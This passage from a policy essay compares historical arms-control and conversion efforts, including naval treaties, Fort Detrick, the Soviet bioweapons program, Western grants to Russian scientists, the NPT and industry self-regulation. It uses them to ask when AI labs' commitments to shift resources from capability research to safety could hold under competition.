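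Japan's ratio also reflects bargaining. Its navy wanted 70 percent of American strength but accepted 60. According to the U.S. Army, American codebreakers knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, which put the United States in a strong negotiating position.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that the United States and Russia both assumed, when they planned their new nuclear forces, that neither would exceed the limits of the later New START treaty. Without that assurance, planners have to prepare for the worst.

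The two readings can be reconciled. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits could help Japan because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. He wanted restraint on the condition that the United States also held back. The treaty recorded that wish and made it possible to act on. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms likewise pace themselves or race depending on what they expect from each other. An agreement can move them from racing to pacing, but it fails if one of them comes to prefer racing whatever the other does.

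On this view, the treaties deserve credit for the years in which the parties wanted mutual restraint but could not have trusted each other without a written limit. These few treaties are too small a sample to establish how many years that was, though statistical studies of many treaties can help.

### How far this applies to AI labs

Substitution probably applies to AI labs at least as strongly as to navies, because labs have more ways to make progress. This table gives possible examples.

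| What a rule limits | Where labs could compete instead |
|---|---|
| The size of the largest training run | Many smaller runs, or more training after the first stage |
| Total compute for training | More efficient methods, or more compute when the model answers |
| The share of compute for capability research | More chips overall, or capability work under a safety label |
| The number of capability researchers | AI agents that do the research |

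The substitute is sometimes worse than the original. A navy with extra cruisers still had fewer battleships, and a lab that has to use less efficient training may still slow down. The limit fails completely only if the substitute is about as good, as MIRVs were, or better, as aircraft carriers turned out to be.

One weakness of the comparison is counting. Chips in a data center are somewhat like launchers, since outsiders can count buildings, power lines and deliveries. But an inspector can't learn what the chips are doing by looking at the hardware, much as one can't tell how many warheads a missile carries by looking at its nose cone. The same cluster can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night. A limit on how labs divide their compute therefore needs inspectors with access to the computers' records, and even they would have to judge whether an experiment counts as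 safety work.

Labs also differ from states in having a government above them. No court could order Japan to keep its cruisers within a limit, but the United States can fine an American lab, inspect it or shut down its data centers. A national law could therefore hold better than any of these treaties did. But no government has authority over both American and Chinese labs, so the two governments would again have to trust or watch each other. New competitors can also enter AI more easily than they could enter a naval arms race. Few countries could build a battleship, while researchers who leave one AI company can take their knowledge to another or start their own.

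Governments had a financial incentive to limit their navies, but AI labs may not have one to cut capability research. Battleships earned no revenue, so a government that stopped building them saved money immediately. A lab that cuts capability research also saves on chips and salaries, but it risks losing the customers and investors who pay for everything else.

Research is also hard to undo. A navy could disable a battleship in six months and scrap it in 18, but labs can't unlearn a training method that several of them already know. So a limit on AI research has to take effect before the discovery it is meant to delay.

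The Washington treaty also ran on a timetable suited to shipbuilding. A two-year notice period for withdrawal could be useful for AI, because a lab that gave notice on the first day of Gan's 18-month takeoff period would still be bound at the end. But the treaty's conference on new technology was to meet only after eight years, which would be too late to close a loophole even if a common rule stretched the takeoff period to 69 months.

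## Moving weapons scientists and laboratories to peaceful work

The naval and nuclear treaties limited weapons but left their designers free to work on something similar. Governments have sometimes also tried to move the designers to peaceful work. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons and offered its weapons laboratories to civilian agencies. After 1991, Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. These cases are the closest historical parallels to moving AI researchers from capabilities to safety.

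### Fort Detrick keeps its buildings and loses its scientists

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research to defenses such as vaccines. The Army no longer needed two of its sites. Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main research center, had 1,792 civilian employees. Pine Bluff in Arkansas, which could produce germs in bulk, had about 300.

In October 1971 Nixon visited Fort Detrick to announce that it would become a center for cancer research. He said in *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick* that "we now have scientists devoting their efforts toward saving life". But most of the weapons scientists had already left. According to GAO's *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*, only 570 of the 1,792 employees remained that December, of whom 423 ran the base and 147 worked in Army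 research. The Department of Agriculture had taken another 20.

Fort Detrick lost staff because of the delay. The federal health department asked for the laboratories in 1970 but had no firm plan for them. Members of Congress proposed $15 million for the conversion, then dropped the proposal to give the department time to decide what it wanted. No agency was eager to run the site either, since that would take about 300 support workers and $6 million. The Army kept as many people as it could, but it let 347 go in August 1971, two months before Nixon's visit.

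GAO compared Fort Detrick with other government laboratories that lost their original purpose at about the same time:

| Laboratory | Possible new user | How ready the new user was | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Bluff | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | It had definite plans and $8 million for the first year, half of it from another agency | The FDA planned to keep all the scientists and technicians and most of the others |
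| NASA electronics laboratory, Boston | Department of Transportation | It was already looking for electronics expertise | Most moved to the new owner |
| Fort Detrick | Health department | It had no firm plan for well over a year | About two thirds left |
| Navy radiation laboratory, San Francisco | Health department | It showed interest for two months but had no budget or vacancies | Many left before the department decided against taking over |

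The staff stayed together where a new employer had work and funding ready for them. Laboratory size also mattered, because Fort Detrick had about 40 times as much space as Pine Bluff, and few agencies could have used all of it.

An AI lab has an advantage because it controls both the researcher's old job and the new one. But it can still make the Army's mistake by moving people before the safety teams have projects and compute for them. The consequences could also be worse, because a frustrated AI researcher can go to a rival, while a bacteriologist who left Fort Detrick had no competing American weapons program to join.

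The transfer of the buildings did last, and about 2,700 people now work on the campus, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*. A contractor, Litton Bionetics, opened the cancer center in June 1972 with 15 employees, according to NCI Frederick's *Echoes from the Past*. It had to build a new research staff, though it may later have hired some of the Army's former scientists. The Cancer Letter's *Frederick Center Should Have Top Scientist As Director* reported that an advisory committee urged the center to find a scientist "of outstanding caliber and stature" to direct its basic research.

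### The Soviet Union does the opposite

In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for on-site checks. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

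At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own program. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The whole program had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and some of its plants could make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, put Biopreparat's workforce at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, and the whole program's at about 70,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives these figures. The total of 70,000 is more than 30 times the civilian staff of Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff combined.

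The program remained hidden until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government to close it, raising the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program but denied that it existed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

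Soviet officials may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Former weapons scientists described compulsory KGB briefings at which they heard that the United States was still developing germ weapons (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Some found this crude, but many had no other information. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited the former weapons laboratories and complained that the tour was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building was much as the Army had left it. Even an empty laboratory in Maryland could not have disproved the Soviet suspicion that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

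The visit also came too late to affect the decision to expand, which the Soviet leadership had made months earlier.

American intelligence made the suspicion worse. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its program. He was part of an older deception campaign that the White House and the CIA did not learn about until early 1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that false beliefs about American work seem to have led Soviet officials to produce more of an anthrax weapon. But Leitenberg, who wrote the book with Zilinskas, concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both findings can be true, since the false reports could have increased anthrax production without being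 the reason the program existed.

The program's supporters inside the Soviet Union probably mattered more. Some defense officials thought germ weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, wanted to keep it. His ally Yuri Ovchinnikov was a leading biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern genetics. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed for the book credited Ovchinnikov with winning political support for the program.

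### Why the United States did not go back

The Soviet program was an extreme case of a rival speeding up after one side stopped, yet the American shift held. The simplest explanation is that American officials saw little military use for germ weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable and a stronger deterrent. The first premise of the four-premise argument about AI labs failed here because being ahead in germ weapons brought little reward.

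Secret American field trials had nevertheless shown that the weapons could kill large numbers of people. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the program, suggests that Nixon played down their value to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb. The two explanations are compatible, since a very deadly weapon can still add little to a large nuclear arsenal, and a country with such an arsenal has good reason to want no one else to have a cheap substitute.

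But a low opinion of the weapons can't be the whole explanation, because part of the Soviet military shared it. The Soviet skeptics lost the argument to a general and a scientist who promised that genetic engineering would make the weapons much better. In the United States, Nixon had already closed the program before researchers published the main breakthroughs in genetic engineering in 1972 and 1973. If the Army had still employed a thousand weapons researchers at Fort Detrick then, some of them would probably have made the same case. Dispersing the staff failed to move them into peaceful work together, but it also left fewer people with an interest in restarting the weapons work.

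Secrecy also helped, because for most of two decades American generals could not point to a confirmed Soviet program and demand one of their own. After Pasechnik exposed the program, the United States pressed Moscow to end it rather than revive American weapons. By then the treaty had banned such weapons for 15 years, and the Soviet systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, according to Leitenberg.

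The United States also gave up less than the change at Fort Detrick suggests. The Army maintained an infectious disease institute there and kept working on defenses, so it still employed people who understood the weapons.

AI labs are in a different position on almost every point. They can see how good a rival's new model is within days of its release, and customers can switch to it. Capability researchers mostly stay at their company or join another one.

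### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do something else

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons suddenly had little money and could go abroad. Salaries and research funding in Russian science collapsed, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, a former senior scientist in the germ weapons program, offered to work for the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian region, and reportedly got no reply.

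The main international response was the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992 and based in Moscow. With support from the United States, the European Union, Russia and other countries, it paid weapons scientists for civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked. A nuclear physicist could earn money from a peaceful project without emigrating or changing professions.

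Money could remove one reason for scientists to sell their knowledge, but it couldn't stop someone determined to sell it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, pointed out that one or two spies could do serious damage, and that knowledge could also leak through travel or the internet. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that foreign specialists studying at institutes in the former Soviet Union were a growing part of the problem. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

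The best evidence on whether the payments worked comes from a survey that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005 in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and compared the answers of those who had received Western or Russian grants with those who hadn't.

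About 20 percent of the 602 scientists, or roughly 120, said they would consider it. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but Russian grants made no such difference.

This evidence is encouraging for the programs, but it has limits. Considering a job is a much smaller step than taking one, and scientists might not answer honestly when asked about working for a hostile state. The grants were also not assigned randomly, so people who applied for Western money may already have preferred to work with the West. If grants went to the most successful scientists, who had less reason to leave, Russian grants should have shown a similar effect. They didn't, which makes this explanation less likely. The difference may be because Western grants were larger, or because contact with foreign colleagues mattered as much as the money.

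*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. That was good for security but a poor result for a program meant to keep them in science. Similarly, capability researchers at a frontier lab who leave the field slow the race a little but do nothing for safety research.

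The center also depended on Russia's consent. Nearly 20 years after the center was founded, Russia was signaling that it would withdraw. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* linked the decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists.

### When the money follows a label

The US Energy Department ran a separate program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired former weapons scientists with American laboratories and companies. The department said it had engaged more than 16,770 scientists in Russia and other countries. In a December 2007 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 97 projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half of the scientists did not claim any weapons experience. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's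 *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the program, agreed to document scientists' backgrounds more carefully and to better measure how many private-sector jobs the program created. But it rejected the auditors' recommendation to reassess whether the program was still needed, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008).

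The audit did not cover the International Science and Technology Center, so it can't show how many of the center's scientists had worked on weapons. The money spent on scientists who had not worked on weapons was not necessarily all wasted. A weapons expert may need younger colleagues to run a civilian project, and a young physicist could also be useful to a hostile government. But the department had reported the number of people it paid as if all of them were weapons scientists.

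This problem can arise whenever a funder pays for a category of people or work. Managers then have a reason to put as much as possible into that category, and the funder may find it easier to count the total than to measure the change it wanted. American research on defenses against germ weapons had the same problem. GAO found that only 17 percent of the $17.7 million the Army spent under one vaccine contract through March 1991 went to work clearly related to germs that intelligence agencies had confirmed as threats. GAO also identified 49 projects in the research program run from Fort Detrick, worth about $47 million, on germs that military intelligence had not assessed as threats. Some officials sincerely thought the program should cover a wider range of germs, so work can drift from its purpose without anyone lying.

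The Soviet program used false or convenient labels for its research. Ovchinnikov got money for genetics by presenting it as weapons research, and Biopreparat then hid weapons research by presenting it as civilian biotechnology.

An AI lab could do the same with the word "safety". Suppose a lab announces that its safety staff has grown from 120 to 240. Of the 120 added, 60 are product reliability testers with new job titles, 40 are new hires and 20 came from capability research. The reported safety staff has doubled, but capability research has lost only 20 people.

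Like the Energy Department's scientists, the 60 product testers may do useful work, but they don't represent a move from capabilities to safety. An auditor couldn't tell this from the total alone and would need each person's previous job and current projects, much as GAO had to look at individual scientists' backgrounds. Even this would miss a capability researcher who joined a safety team and kept making models more capable.

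### Why some laboratories changed and others didn't

In 1992 Yeltsin promised the American and British leaders that he would close the germ weapons program and dismiss the officers who ran it, but he did neither. That September, Russia agreed to let the two countries into its military biological laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. In 2016 Zilinskas wrote that these laboratories were still as secret as in Soviet times, so nobody outside could establish whether weapons work had stopped.

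American and European aid helped convert the laboratories of Biopreparat and the Soviet agriculture ministry. The people who provided the aid gained access to the sites, so they could confirm that the laboratories were doing legitimate civilian work, according to Leitenberg. He also found that virtually no weapons knowledge seems to have spread from the program to other countries.

The two groups of laboratories had belonged to the same program, but the military ones still had powerful supporters. The officers who had advised Yeltsin to continue the program kept their posts. Aid and inspections may have persuaded the civilian laboratories to change, or Russia may have opened only the sites that it no longer wanted for weapons.

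Funding had a clearer effect on where scientists went than on whether weapons work stopped. At Pine Bluff, new funding was ready in time for the FDA to plan to keep the scientists. At Fort Detrick, it came too late for most of the scientists there, but the weapons work ended anyway. In Russia, Western grants seem to have made scientists less willing to work for hostile states, but the military laboratories could stay closed to outsiders as long as the Russian government supported them.

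Each country responded less to its rival's behavior than race models might suggest. The Soviet Union expanded its program despite American restraint, and the United States did not restart its own after discovering the Soviet one. Domestic demand for weapons work better predicted what happened next in both countries.

By that measure, AI labs resemble the Russian military laboratories more than Fort Detrick, because demand for capability research is still strong. A lab can easily pay its safety researchers as much as its capability researchers, but equal pay doesn't reduce that demand. Outside checks on what the transferred staff are doing would therefore have to continue for years.

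## Comparative studies of which commitments hold under competition

The battleship limits and the closing of Fort Detrick's weapons program each have several possible explanations, and a single case isn't enough to tell which is right. Studies that compare many treaties or companies can help more, but one problem with them is that governments and companies tend to choose promises they expect to keep.

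### Easy promises and hard ones

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that countries keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and social or economic upheaval. If they are right, talks, technical help and better reporting improve compliance more than penalties do, and penalties are expensive and can start a cycle of retaliation.

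Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that this makes penalties unnecessary. Compliance could be high because governments avoid signing difficult treaties. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether rehearsals matter. Orchestras that have lost three quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

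Compliance therefore means little without a measure of how much a treaty requires. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a country would have done anyway. OpenAI's score of 83 percent on its White House commitments, which did not specify any amount of compute, could reflect high compliance with shallow commitments.

In their model, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariff while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other cancels the agreement for a number of periods. With the payoffs in the example, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Cuts of more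 than about 37 percent can't be sustained even if the punishment is permanent cancellation.

The penalty doesn't have to match the harm done to the other country. It only has to cost the cheater more than cheating gains.

By this reasoning, an agreement to raise safety's share of research compute from 6 to 12 percent might need little enforcement, since a lab that broke it would gain only about eleven days a year. An agreement to cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute would be much more tempting to break.

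Trade agreements fit the model well. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Fishing agreements also fit the model. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions, including rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets, often broke weakly enforced limits.

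### Replies to Downs and colleagues

The 1987 missile ban and the strategic arms treaty that followed it, START, are awkward exceptions to the model because they required large cuts but contained little enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit this, but they question how deep the treaties were, because the Soviet Union was changing so quickly that its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have built. They may be right, but this makes their theory hard to test. Nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty, so anyone can argue that a seemingly deep treaty was shallow.

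Their larger concession is that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. A country that no longer wants a weapon will give it up without the threat of a penalty, as the United States did with germ weapons. But they argue that governments know much less about how to change each other's interests than about how to punish a breach.

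The Chayes side also argues that openness can deter cheating without sanctions, because a country that expects to be caught expects to gain less. This only works if other countries respond to the cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose writers are skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on breaches and keeps following agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better detection adds little deterrence by itself.

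Negotiators may want weak penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to be worth paying when an industry is desperate for protection. OpenAI's clause on reckless rivals similarly lets it relax its commitments, but without a penalty.

### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why countries so often refuse inspections meant to detect cheating. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons also learns how the base works and how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without putting the inspected country in danger, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

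Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose two countries together gain 20 by avoiding an arms race, and a deal gives all 20 to the country under inspection. That country could secretly try to build new weapons. One attempt lowers its payoff by 1, has a 20 percent chance of success, and adds 50 if it works.

1. The attempt brings in 9 on average (0.2 × 50 − 1).
2. The country loses the 20 if the attempt succeeds, because the other side then sees the weapons. It also loses the 20 if the attempt fails and inspectors notice it.
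3. If inspectors notice a failed attempt with probability τ, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 20.

The loss is at least 9 when inspectors notice at least 31 percent of failed attempts (τ). If the weapons would bring a gain of 100 instead of 50, inspectors need to notice about 94 percent. If monitoring good enough to catch more than 60 percent would also show the other country where to strike, a deal is possible only when the gain is 50.

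If inspections carry no such danger, the model always allows a deal, however much a country could gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues, by contrast, find limits on how deep an agreement can go. The results differ mostly because a cheater in the tariff model gains for a full period before the other country reacts, while good enough inspections allow a reaction almost at once. Fast detection can therefore replace some of the penalty, which agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that pacing lasts longer when rivals can see each other's progress sooner.

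One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that hid the programs also protected him personally, and he lived in some of the palaces inspectors wanted to search. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

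Britain had a milder version of the problem between the world wars, when its navy opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

American and Soviet negotiators eased the trade-off in 1987. They dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time, and the United States devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving one factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could also help by telling each side only whether the other had kept its promise. But both sides would have to trust the third party not to leak.

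The three sets of negotiations, over Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, concerned arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That share indicates how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence is also mainly about what officials believed or said, and an official who dislikes a deal for other reasons can object that inspections are dangerous.

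Coe and Vaynman attribute the battleship treaty's success to how easily spies could see a battleship under construction. Downs and colleagues, however, cite historians who found that the United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and that one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than announced. Both accounts are plausible, since spies could count ships much more easily than they could weigh them.

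### When civilian and military work look the same

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a weapon resembles something civilian, and they are riskier when other secrets are nearby. A technology can have one of these problems without the other.

Nuclear fuel production is hard to verify mainly because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and inspectors must look closely to tell which. But nuclear plants have few other uses and usually stand apart from the rest of a country's military and industry, so inspectors can examine one in detail without learning much about the country's army or economy. This helps explain why so many countries let them in.

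Weapons in space have both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and companies used satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union made three failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much. Worsening relations also hurt the talks, but the two governments reached agreements on missiles in the same period.

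Missiles had been hard to limit too. In the early 1960s the Soviet space program and the Soviet military used the same rockets and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement that followed in 1972. But missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart, and it is hard to say which change mattered more.

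AI research is much closer to satellites than to nuclear fuel, because the records that would show what a lab's chips are doing also contain its most valuable methods. Labs worry that inspectors will pass those methods to competitors, not that someone will bomb them. Chemical companies had the same worry in the 1990s, when they pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, a lab could lose customers because of an inspector's report, while Saddam Hussein could have lost his life, so labs may accept more intrusive inspections than he did.

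### Did the nuclear treaty change anyone's plans?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nearly all its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and opens their nuclear plants to inspectors. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to build a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

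This record has the same weakness as the orchestra's. A country that never wanted the bomb loses nothing by joining, so its compliance is little evidence that the treaty works. Another might want the bomb but join under pressure from allies, then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions make a weapons program too risky. A third might join under one government and regret it under the next. All three look the same in the data, and the second and third have good reason to pretend they never wanted the bomb.

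The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in their 2016 study *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

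Countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

This is probably the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty changed behavior. It is also stronger than the evidence from 13 earlier studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. But matching can only account for differences researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS still thinks the treaty's true effect may be impossible to establish. So few countries have tried to build a bomb that reclassifying a handful of them can also change the results.

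If the finding is right, Downs and colleagues' warning about easy promises explains only part of the NPT's record. The finding doesn't refute their point about enforcement, because the treaty's members face inspections and sometimes sanctions.

### Companies that regulate each other

Some industries have tried to hold their members to common standards. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that every member of their main trade association had to adopt. For its first decade or so, the program had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

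*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with similar companies outside it. It uses the pollution reports that American factories, whether or not their owners were members, had to file with the government from 1987 onward. Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with. After joining, they improved no faster than nonmembers, and in some estimates they improved more slowly.

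Chemical factories generally became cleaner in those years, so the association could truthfully report that its members were improving. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the program had made no measurable difference. A safety program at AI companies could likewise look successful if every lab was already spending more on safety. However, the chemical program covered more than toxic pollution, and its codes may have done more to prevent accidents or make transport safer. The association later began to require outside certification.

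American nuclear operators set up a stricter system after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. All of them joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps each plant's grade confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare with the others. The operators' shared insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

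The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a plant down, and this power seems to have mattered. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board again, and the company replaced its top managers.

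Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no outsiders to compare its members with and can't separate the effect of the inspections from that of the regulator. The operators had less reason to cheat than AI labs do. In the 1980s most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for each other's customers, so they could share safety lessons freely. They also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them.

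Oil tankers are a better test, because their owners did compete. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged from three to more than 30 times the legal limit. After 1978 the rules required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so it no longer mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner who had to install them did.

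The rule requiring tanks was easier to check than the old limit on discharges. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, but nobody can watch every ship at sea. The penalty also increased, since a port could detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Scholars who favor openness and those who favor penalties both cite this case as support, but detection and punishment improved together, so the case can't show which side is right. A rule on how labs divide their compute more closely resembles the old limit on discharges, because the work it governs happens out of sight.

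### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making them and taken business from those that joined. To prevent this, the treaty required members to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that hadn't joined. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

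Downs and colleagues nevertheless count the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty, because most of the early cuts came before it was ratified. They also cite economists who thought companies were ready to make those cuts anyway. They don't discuss the trade limits, and their evidence covers only the treaty's first years, when members had to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later agreed to end nearly all production of them, by 1996 in rich countries.

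The trade limits probably helped, but other things did too. Large chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Because the threat of trade limits worked partly by persuading countries to join, members rarely had to impose them, which makes their effect hard to measure.

One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to limit them until 2016. This was another case of substitution, but it undermined the ozone treaty far less than putting more warheads on each missile undermined limits on missiles.

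### Five conditions

These studies suggest five conditions under which a commitment is more likely to hold while rivals compete. The ratings in the table are judgments, because no study has tested all five together.

| Condition | Support | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can observe the limited quantity | Strong | Coe and Vaynman's cases; tankers after 1978 | Responsible Care failed even though members' pollution was public |
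| The rule covers close substitutes | Moderate | Cruisers after 1922; warheads after 1972 | The ozone treaty worked although it left out one group of substitutes for decades |
| A breach costs more than it gains | Strong in theory, moderate in practice | World trade rules; tankers; Responsible Care as a failure | A few deep arms treaties had little enforcement |
| Leaving is slow | Weak | Notice periods give rivals time to respond | The NPT allows withdrawal after three months, but only one country has left |
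| The main rivals are inside | Moderate | Race models; the ozone treaty's trade limits | INPO and the ozone treaty had other advantages |

Observation and penalties depend on each other to be effective. Anyone could look up a chemical company's pollution, but members that failed to improve faced no penalty. The early limits on oil discharges had the opposite weakness, since even a large fine has little effect if nobody catches the ship.

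The evidence suggests that the consequences of leaving a treaty matter more than the time it takes to leave. Japan gave the two years' notice required by the naval treaty, then left. A country can leave the NPT quickly, but doing so signals to others that it may want a bomb. A long notice period could still be worth having in AI, where a lead of a few months may be decisive.

An agreement can survive without every rival joining. The NPT has survived without India, Pakistan and Israel, partly because most members don't see them as their main threat, and India and Pakistan are chiefly each other's rivals. Downs and colleagues also suspect that large groups often settle for shallow agreements, and that a few countries willing to enforce strict rules might achieve more. For AI, this is a reason to start with the handful of companies at the frontier rather than everyone who trains models, though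 starting small doesn't help if one of those companies stays out.

This list has the same selection problem as the treaties it is based on. Rivals that already want restraint are more likely to accept inspectors, penalties and slow exits, so these features may partly reflect a willingness to cooperate rather than cause it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching reduces this problem for one treaty, and King and Lenox's comparison with non-members reduces it for one industry. The other evidence comes mostly from case studies and models, which can show how a condition would work but not how much difference it makes.

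## Proposed binding rules for AI labs

No American law limits how fast a lab may develop AI or sets how much compute it must devote to safety. By December 2026 there were several proposals to change this, as well as one voluntary agreement. The comparative studies suggest five questions to ask about each. Can others observe what it limits? Does it cover close substitutes? Would a lab lose more than it gained by breaching it? Does leaving it take a long time? Does it include the main rivals?

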